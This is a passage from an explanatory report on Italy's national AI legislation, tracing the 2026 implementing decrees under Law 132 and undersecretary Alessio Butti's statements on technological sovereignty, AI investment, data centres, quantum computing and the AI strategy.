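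The Garante's role became clearer between the June draft and the final text. ANCE's *Consiglio dei Ministri n. 185 del 4 agosto 2026* (2026) reports that the cabinet spelled out the Garante's powers and limited them to AI used in law enforcement, migration and asylum, and border control. Studio Cataldi also includes justice. Its version is more likely to be right, because it describes the published decree and refers to the article of the AI Act that also covers justice. On either account, the Garante gained supervision in fields where the Act requires an independent authority, and ACN kept the rest. This partly meets the objection the opposition had raised in Parliament.

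### Dismissals, hiring and training

Decree 179 also addressed a complaint raised in the Senate debate of September 2025 that the law did not forbid dismissals decided by an algorithm. Employers may no longer hire, discipline or dismiss someone, or change the terms of employment, based solely on automated processing. A dismissal that breaks this rule is void. The AI Act expressly allows member states to give workers more protection than it does, so this addition has a clearer legal basis than most.

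The final text makes a considerable exception for recruitment. The cabinet specified that searching for and selecting candidates does not count as a final decision on employment, even when a candidate fails to reach the next stage. The new ban therefore does not stop a company from letting software reject most CVs before a person looks at any. Rejected applicants still have some protection under the GDPR, which restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects on people, but they gain little from the new rule.

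The decree brings forward the start of sandboxes and gives small firms and start-ups preferential treatment in them. It also regulates AI in education, the professions, health care and public administration. The cabinet added an article to involve the regions. Italpress' *Ok del Cdm al decreto legislativo sull'IA* (2026) reported 100 million euros for training teachers. Law 132 required that the decree not increase overall public spending, so this money would have to come from existing funds.

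### Policing and liability

Facial recognition caused the most trouble. The AI Act bans the police from identifying people remotely and in real time in public places, but allows exceptions for finding certain victims and missing people, preventing a terrorist attack or another imminent threat to life, and locating suspects of listed serious crimes. To use these exceptions, a country must pass its own law requiring prior authorisation from a judicial or independent administrative authority, except in urgent cases.

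In late July a Commission spokesperson said that facial recognition in public places was a prohibited practice, calling this "a clear ban". Sky TG24's *Riconoscimento facciale, il governo approva il decreto. Cosa cambia* (2026) connects this warning with changes the cabinet made a week later, and reports that the governing parties had also disagreed among themselves. The final decree kept the basic scheme but required both a prosecutor and a judge to check requests, ruled out a permanent biometric archive and strengthened the Garante's role. The spokesperson's statement left out the exceptions to the ban, so it does not prove that the Italian scheme was unlawful. But the changes suggest that the government was not prepared to defend the weaker safeguards in the first draft.

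The decree also makes it easier to sue over damage caused by AI. According to NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026), courts now presume a causal link between a breach of the rules and the damage. Without this presumption, victims would have to prove that the breach caused the damage, which is difficult because they often cannot see how a system reached its result.

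Zazoom's *In vigore il primo articolo del Codice penale sull'intelligenza artificiale* (2026) reported that a new article of the criminal code deals with the security and oversight of AI systems. Law 132 had called for offences covering people who deliberately or negligently fail to adopt or update security measures, if the failure puts lives, public safety or the security of the state in concrete danger. But the delegation on unlawful uses of AI did not itself set a maximum sentence, which the Senate's justice committee had said the Constitution requires. A defendant could therefore try to challenge the new offence on that ground.

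Under Law 132, the Prime Minister and the justice minister were to propose the decrees on unlawful uses of AI, with the agreement of the interior minister. Butti had no formal role in proposing them.

### The amended AI Act

While Italy was writing its decrees, the EU changed the law they were meant to implement. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments as part of a package to simplify EU digital rules, and these became Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. Most of the rules for high-risk systems were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026. Fabi (2026), in *AI Act dal 2 agosto 2026, obblighi in vigore e rinvii*, reported that they had been postponed to 2027, but that transparency duties for chatbots and AI-generated content would start in August as planned.

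At its meeting of 4 August, the Italian cabinet updated the authorities decree to match the amended Act and approved a separate bill on EU legislation that includes further measures on AI. The published summary of the meeting contains no opinion on the delay and does not identify Butti or any other member of the government as a supporter or opponent.

The delay means that ACN and the other Italian authorities have their powers but cannot yet enforce the duties for most high-risk systems. The presumption in civil cases probably also helps fewer victims, since a company cannot breach a duty that does not yet apply. The delay also extends the justice ministry's interim power to authorise AI in the courts, which lasts until the Act is fully in operation.

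### Was Italy first?

Denmark's parliament passed a law connected with the AI Act in May 2025, four months before the Italian Senate's final vote on Law 132, but the Danish law mainly names the national authorities and gives them powers. *La nuova legge italiana sull'IA* (2025), a memo by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, calls Italy the first member state with a comprehensive framework law on the development and use of AI. That description is sound, because Law 132 covers health, work, the courts, copyright and crime.

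Mantovano went further on 10 June 2026. Radiocor's *AI* quotes him as calling Italy the first nation with a comprehensive national set of AI rules, thanks to Law 132 and the two decrees. South Korea had passed a broad AI law in December 2024, which took effect in January 2026, so his claim is overstated unless he meant only the EU. Both decrees were also still drafts that day, so the claim was premature, as Butti's had been in April 2024.

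## Butti on sovereignty, investment and the pace of AI, 2025 to 2026

Law 132 adds almost nothing to public spending, yet Butti has presented it as industrial policy as much as regulation. In interviews and speeches since September 2025, he has tied it to the wider aim of technological sovereignty, meaning a state's control over the data, infrastructure and technology it depends on. Some of the measures he describes already exist, while others are his own proposals or plans the government is still working on.

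### One billion euros for AI companies

Article 23 of the law authorises up to one billion euros of equity investment in companies that operate in Italy and work on AI, cybersecurity or related technologies such as quantum computing and telecommunications. CDP Venture Capital, which belongs to the group of the state-controlled lender Cassa Depositi e Prestiti (CDP), manages the investments and can make them through new funds or ones it already runs.

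The billion euros is existing money from a public venture capital fund that dates from 2018, as the Chamber of Deputies' budget office explained in June 2025. The government reported that the fund's account held about 1.77 billion euros, enough to cover the whole sum. That figure came from papers written for the original bill, so the budget office asked the government to confirm it.

Most of the money is for start-ups and innovative small firms, but some can go to larger companies that might become "national champions", according to Cruciani's *Intelligenza artificiale, sì alla legge. C'è un miliardo* (2025). Butti told her that his top two priorities were combining AI with robotics and building good datasets that developers can lawfully use. He called the copies that publishers must deposit with libraries a very rich mine for such datasets. Two days later he told a newspaper in Como, his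 home area, that the idea was to pay for useful applications rather than hand out grants. His examples were platforms for tourism and logistics, and cybersecurity for supply chains (Roncoroni, *I vantaggi dell'"AI Act"*, 2025).

Butti also told Cruciani that his department would have an important role in deciding where the billion goes and how to increase it. Under the law, the department, ACN and the enterprise ministry all have representatives on the funds' governing bodies, and the ministry is the investor.

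In October 2025 Butti told Astorri that the money would help create an Italian AI champion. He added that the government was considering a guarantee fund for AI alone, like the existing one for small firms. Under such a scheme the state promises to cover part of a bank loan if the borrower cannot repay it, so banks lend more readily. Butti described the fund as an idea for a committee of ministers to work out and gave no amount or date.

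The opposition thought the billion was too small for these ambitions. Antonio Nicita, deputy leader of the Democratic Party's senators, told Alfieri that the sum showed how little the government believed in AI and how little it wanted to practise the "digital sovereignism" the majority advertised. Luigi Nave of the Five Star Movement called the comparison with French and German investment disastrous. In the same article, Butti cited the billion to answer a different complaint, that the law was too generic, but did not defend its size.

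Nicita's objection that the sum is too small is strong against the plan for a champion but weaker against the support for start-ups. The sum is almost seven times the 150 million euros that Butti had announced for AI start-ups in 2023, and it could help many small firms that apply existing AI models. A company that trains its own large models needs far more. In September 2025, the month Parliament passed the law, the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML put 1.3 billion euros into Mistral, a French AI developer. That is more than Italy's ceiling for AI, cybersecurity, quantum computing and telecommunications together.

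Butti gave these interviews in the weeks around the law's entry into force, before it could have produced results. Article 23 sets a maximum investment but does not require CDP Venture Capital to reach it, so that figure does not show how much companies have since received.

### What Butti means by sovereignty

Butti gave his fullest explanation in an undated interview with Il Sole 24 Ore, *Data centres require energy planning; it is short-sighted to rule out SRMs*. The interviewer asked about a proposed EU law on cloud computing and AI that would encourage buyers to choose European suppliers. Butti rejected the word "protectionism" and spoke of "selective and proportionate sovereignty". He wanted an open market for ordinary services and stricter conditions on security, location and control for strategic ones. He said Europe still needed foreign investment but could not depend entirely on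 non-European technology for public data, health care, defence or energy.

This position is hard to reconcile with his opposition in Parliament, in September 2025, to Basso's motion on keeping strategic and sensitive public data in Italy. The motion looks like the selective approach he later described. He may have had EU law in mind, since the Commission had already objected to a preference for Italian data centres. A preference for European suppliers, set by the EU itself, would not raise the same problem.

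The most developed part of his programme is the National Strategic Hub, a cloud service for public bodies. On 25 June 2026 he called it the strongbox of Italy's data and said "we" had developed it, according to Quotidiano.net remarks reproduced in Zazoom's *Tech sottosegretario Butti* (2026). The previous government had designed the hub and awarded the contract before he took office. The telecoms company TIM holds 45% of it. Butti told Il Sole 24 Ore that the hub could benefit if the postal company Poste Italiane took control by buying both TIM and CDP's 20% stake in the hub. Some of the hub's services run on software from American companies such as Microsoft and Google, so Italian ownership does not remove foreign technology.

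Butti said in the same June remarks that a strongbox was not enough and that Italy also had to improve the quality of its data. He said the country needed a data agency too, and that the government was working on one "to guarantee sovereignty". He did not explain how its tasks would differ from those of AgID, which already helps public bodies go digital.

Italy also helped set up a consortium of EU countries for a federated cloud, in which separate providers keep their own facilities but follow common standards so that customers can use them together. Butti told Il Sole 24 Ore that Italy had become the consortium's executive vice-chair. In July 2026 he told a managers' conference that companies were asking for such a cloud. He also said that Italian firms had made a big leap in adopting AI but still struggled compared with American and Chinese ones, as the news agency Adnkronos reported in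 OlbiaNotizie's *Innovazione, Butti* (2026).

### Data centres

Law 132 does not regulate the construction of data centres. Butti told Alfieri in September 2025 that measures on sustainable data centres would go into a separate decree. By November 2026 the Chamber had passed a bill delegating the subject to the government, and the Senate was examining the bill.

Butti wants to use that bill to sort data centres by what they do. He set out three classes in il Giornale's *Alessio Butti* (2026), an interview of 11 November:

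| Class | Use | His examples |
|---|---|---|
| A | Everyday digital services | Email, general cloud services, streaming |
| B | Running AI models that developers have already trained | A hospital analysing scans while keeping control of the data; a factory detecting defects |
| C | Training large models and the most advanced supercomputing | Italian companies and researchers developing their own models |

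Butti said Italy had to grow in class C. He called the classification a proposal he would like to add to the bill, so it was not yet government policy.

The proposal responds to a shortage of electricity. According to Butti, requests to connect data centres to the grid rose from 30 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 100 gigawatts in August 2026. Some of these projects are speculative, and he wants developers to lose their reserved power if they miss agreed construction milestones. He also fears that commercial content could take electricity from hospitals, security and transport. He favours sites in the south, where undersea cables land, and the reuse of old industrial areas. He told Il Sole 24 Ore that it would be short-sighted to rule out small nuclear reactors as a future source of power.

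The classes would be hard to apply because, as Butti admitted, one building can do all three kinds of work. They also don't restrict ownership, so an American company could build a class C centre. The questions he wants officials to ask before approving a project would probably matter more for sovereignty. They include who will control the data and how much computing capacity the owner will reserve for Italian research.

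At a conference in October 2026, Butti warned that large private groups could form an oligopoly that harms the public interest, and proposed that small operators join forces in federated data centres, as Federica Meta (2026) reported in *Data center, Butti punta sui modelli federati e piccoli operatori*. He also made international investment a priority there, and a year earlier he had told Roncoroni that large companies' spending on data centres showed Italy had become attractive again. The two aims can coexist if foreign companies build most of the capacity and small Italian operators keep a share of the market, but the investors who can afford the largest centres are the groups he worries about.

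### Quantum technology

At the June 2026 event in Milan, Butti said that Italy was bound to chase others on AI but could be a leading player in quantum computing, according to an ANSA headline carried by Zazoom. Quantum computers use the physics of very small particles and could solve some problems that ordinary computers cannot.

In July 2025 the government approved a national quantum strategy covering research, security, industry, training and computing infrastructure (Il Riformista, *L'Italia è già entrata nella competizione quantistica*, 2026). Butti has described Q-ARCA, a project with the defence ministry for a publicly governed platform that would combine supercomputing, AI and quantum computing. In June 2026 scientists, companies and public institutions signed an agreement creating the Volta Forum, an alliance for innovation. On that occasion Butti said that there was no autonomy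 without infrastructure and "control of key technologies" (Licata, *Sovranità, nasce il Volta Forum*, 2026).

Volta B1, the quantum computer that opened in Como in October 2026, meets the first of these conditions better than the second. It has more than 4,400 qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, and ranks second in Europe in its category after a German machine, according to Meta (2026), in *Volta B1, inaugurato a Como il computer quantistico da 4.400 qubit*. It is an annealer, a specialised machine that searches for good solutions to problems such as managing a telephone network. Italian researchers and firms can now experiment on a machine in Italy, but they still rely on a foreign supplier, the North American company D-Wave, for the core technology.

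In January 2026 Butti also acknowledged to Cimmarusti (2026), in *«Dopo il Pnrr servono finanziamenti più stabili»*, that Italian quantum research was good but fragmented and had produced few start-ups. The research ministry had allocated 229 million euros to the field between 2021 and 2024, largely from the temporary, EU-funded recovery plan. He wanted funding planned over several years and better access to test equipment for start-ups. Italy may have a better chance in quantum because the field is younger, but these problems make his prediction of a leading role optimistic.

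He has also looked for partners in the United States. In September 2026 he led an Italian delegation to New York, North Carolina's Research Triangle and Washington, aiming to turn the two countries' technology alliance into investment (il Giornale, *Dal quantum al 6G, la missione di Butti negli Stati Uniti*, 2026). The trip fits his "selective" sovereignty, under which Italy accepts foreign money and technology as long as it keeps control of its most sensitive services.

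### Updating the AI strategy

Butti has a more formal role in the national AI strategy, which his department drafts. The department must consult the ministers for enterprise, universities and defence, and AgID and ACN must agree to the text. The interministerial committee for the digital transition must approve a strategy at least every two years.

In February 2026 Butti wrote to Meloni that the 2024-2026 strategy needed updating. He then asked the three ministries for names, and on 6 May he signed a decree on the Prime Minister's behalf creating a committee to help him prepare the 2026-2028 strategy. Greco is again the coordinator, and Benanti and Raffiotta have returned. As in 2023, the committee works confidentially and directly under Butti.

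The committee's make-up has changed, though. According to the decree from the Presidenza del Consiglio dei Ministri, four of its thirteen members come from the three ministries and the legal department of the Prime Minister's office. AgID and ACN also have representatives in the secretariat that drafts its papers. In 2023 the government could depart from the experts' advice after they had finished, as it did on the choice of authorities. This time the offices concerned can object while the committee is still writing, which may make the document less independent but the government more likely to carry it out. The committee has until 31 January 2027, and Butti can reconvene it after that.

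### From "boundaries" to "fewer rules"

On 1 October 2025, days before the law took effect, Butti defended it against critics who saw it only as red tape. He told Da Rold (2025), in *Regole certe per supportare la crescita di start-up e aziende innovative*, that AI needed boundaries because its potential and risks were both enormous. He also said the law gave companies a "clear and stable" framework that would guide investment and help small firms bring products to market faster.

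Butti took a different tone at an Adnkronos event on 26 November 2026, where he compared AI to the telegraph cable that permanently linked Europe and America in 1866 and suddenly sped up the flow of information. He said technology often changes faster than people can understand its effects, and that rules may be obsolete before they are approved. This was why, he said, he and his fellow legislators had taken a long-term approach of "fewer rules, more vision".

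The two statements do not directly contradict each other. In November Butti was describing the government's existing approach and did not propose repealing anything. A country can set firm limits on AI without writing many detailed rules. A month earlier, in Naples, he had said that AI and quantum computing needed rules, laws and sanctions, according to another Adnkronos report in OlbiaNotizie. In June he had also taken credit for regulation, telling Caruso in *Butti e l'Italia che progredisce nel segno dell'IA* (2026) that the EU had named Italy as the first country to build national AI governance.

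Law 132 and its two decrees nevertheless added criminal offences and many detailed rules to those of the AI Act. "Fewer rules" is therefore a poor description of what Italy did, although it suits the parts of the law that state general principles.

Butti's point about obsolete rules, which he had already made to deputies in 2025, is sound for technical details but applies less to basic limits. For example, the rule that a judge must decide a case does not depend on which AI model a court uses. Criminal offences also have to be precise, so "vision" cannot replace them. If rules age quickly, the government could revise them more often instead of writing fewer, but frequent revision would weaken the stability Butti promised companies in 2025.

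### Risks, human control and international agreements

In the November speech Butti also said innovation accelerates further when AI helps to design other technology. He presented this mainly as an opportunity, since it would leave more time for people's problems. He said the government was responding by investing in skills, training and collaboration.

Butti's most detailed discussion of risk concerns health care. In his October 2025 article *Artificial intelligence in healthcare*, he put excessive delegation first, "thinking that the algorithm can decide for us", and wanted to strengthen human responsibility for care. He then named attacks on health data and a two-speed health service in which only some patients and doctors have access to new tools. These are risks of relying too much on AI in ordinary medical work, and are not evidence of his view on whether people could lose control of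 the most advanced models.

According to Mantovani's *IA e quantum, Butti dal Vaticano* (2026), Butti returned to technological sovereignty at a Vatican summit in October 2026, where he presented Italy's quantum strategy and received a medal. Quotidiano.net, reproduced in Zazoom's *IA e quantum il piano del Governo dal Vaticano Butti* (2026), reported that the summit's message was to protect national infrastructure and keep people at the centre of decisions, but did not attribute this message to Butti in particular.

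Butti told Alfieri in September 2025 that the government had considered a round-the-clock task force to act as soon as manipulated content began to spread. He called deepfakes an extremely delicate subject that required agreements between countries. The argument is a good one, because a national criminal law has limited force against a video posted from abroad, but it concerns the spread of harmful content and not limits on developing AI.
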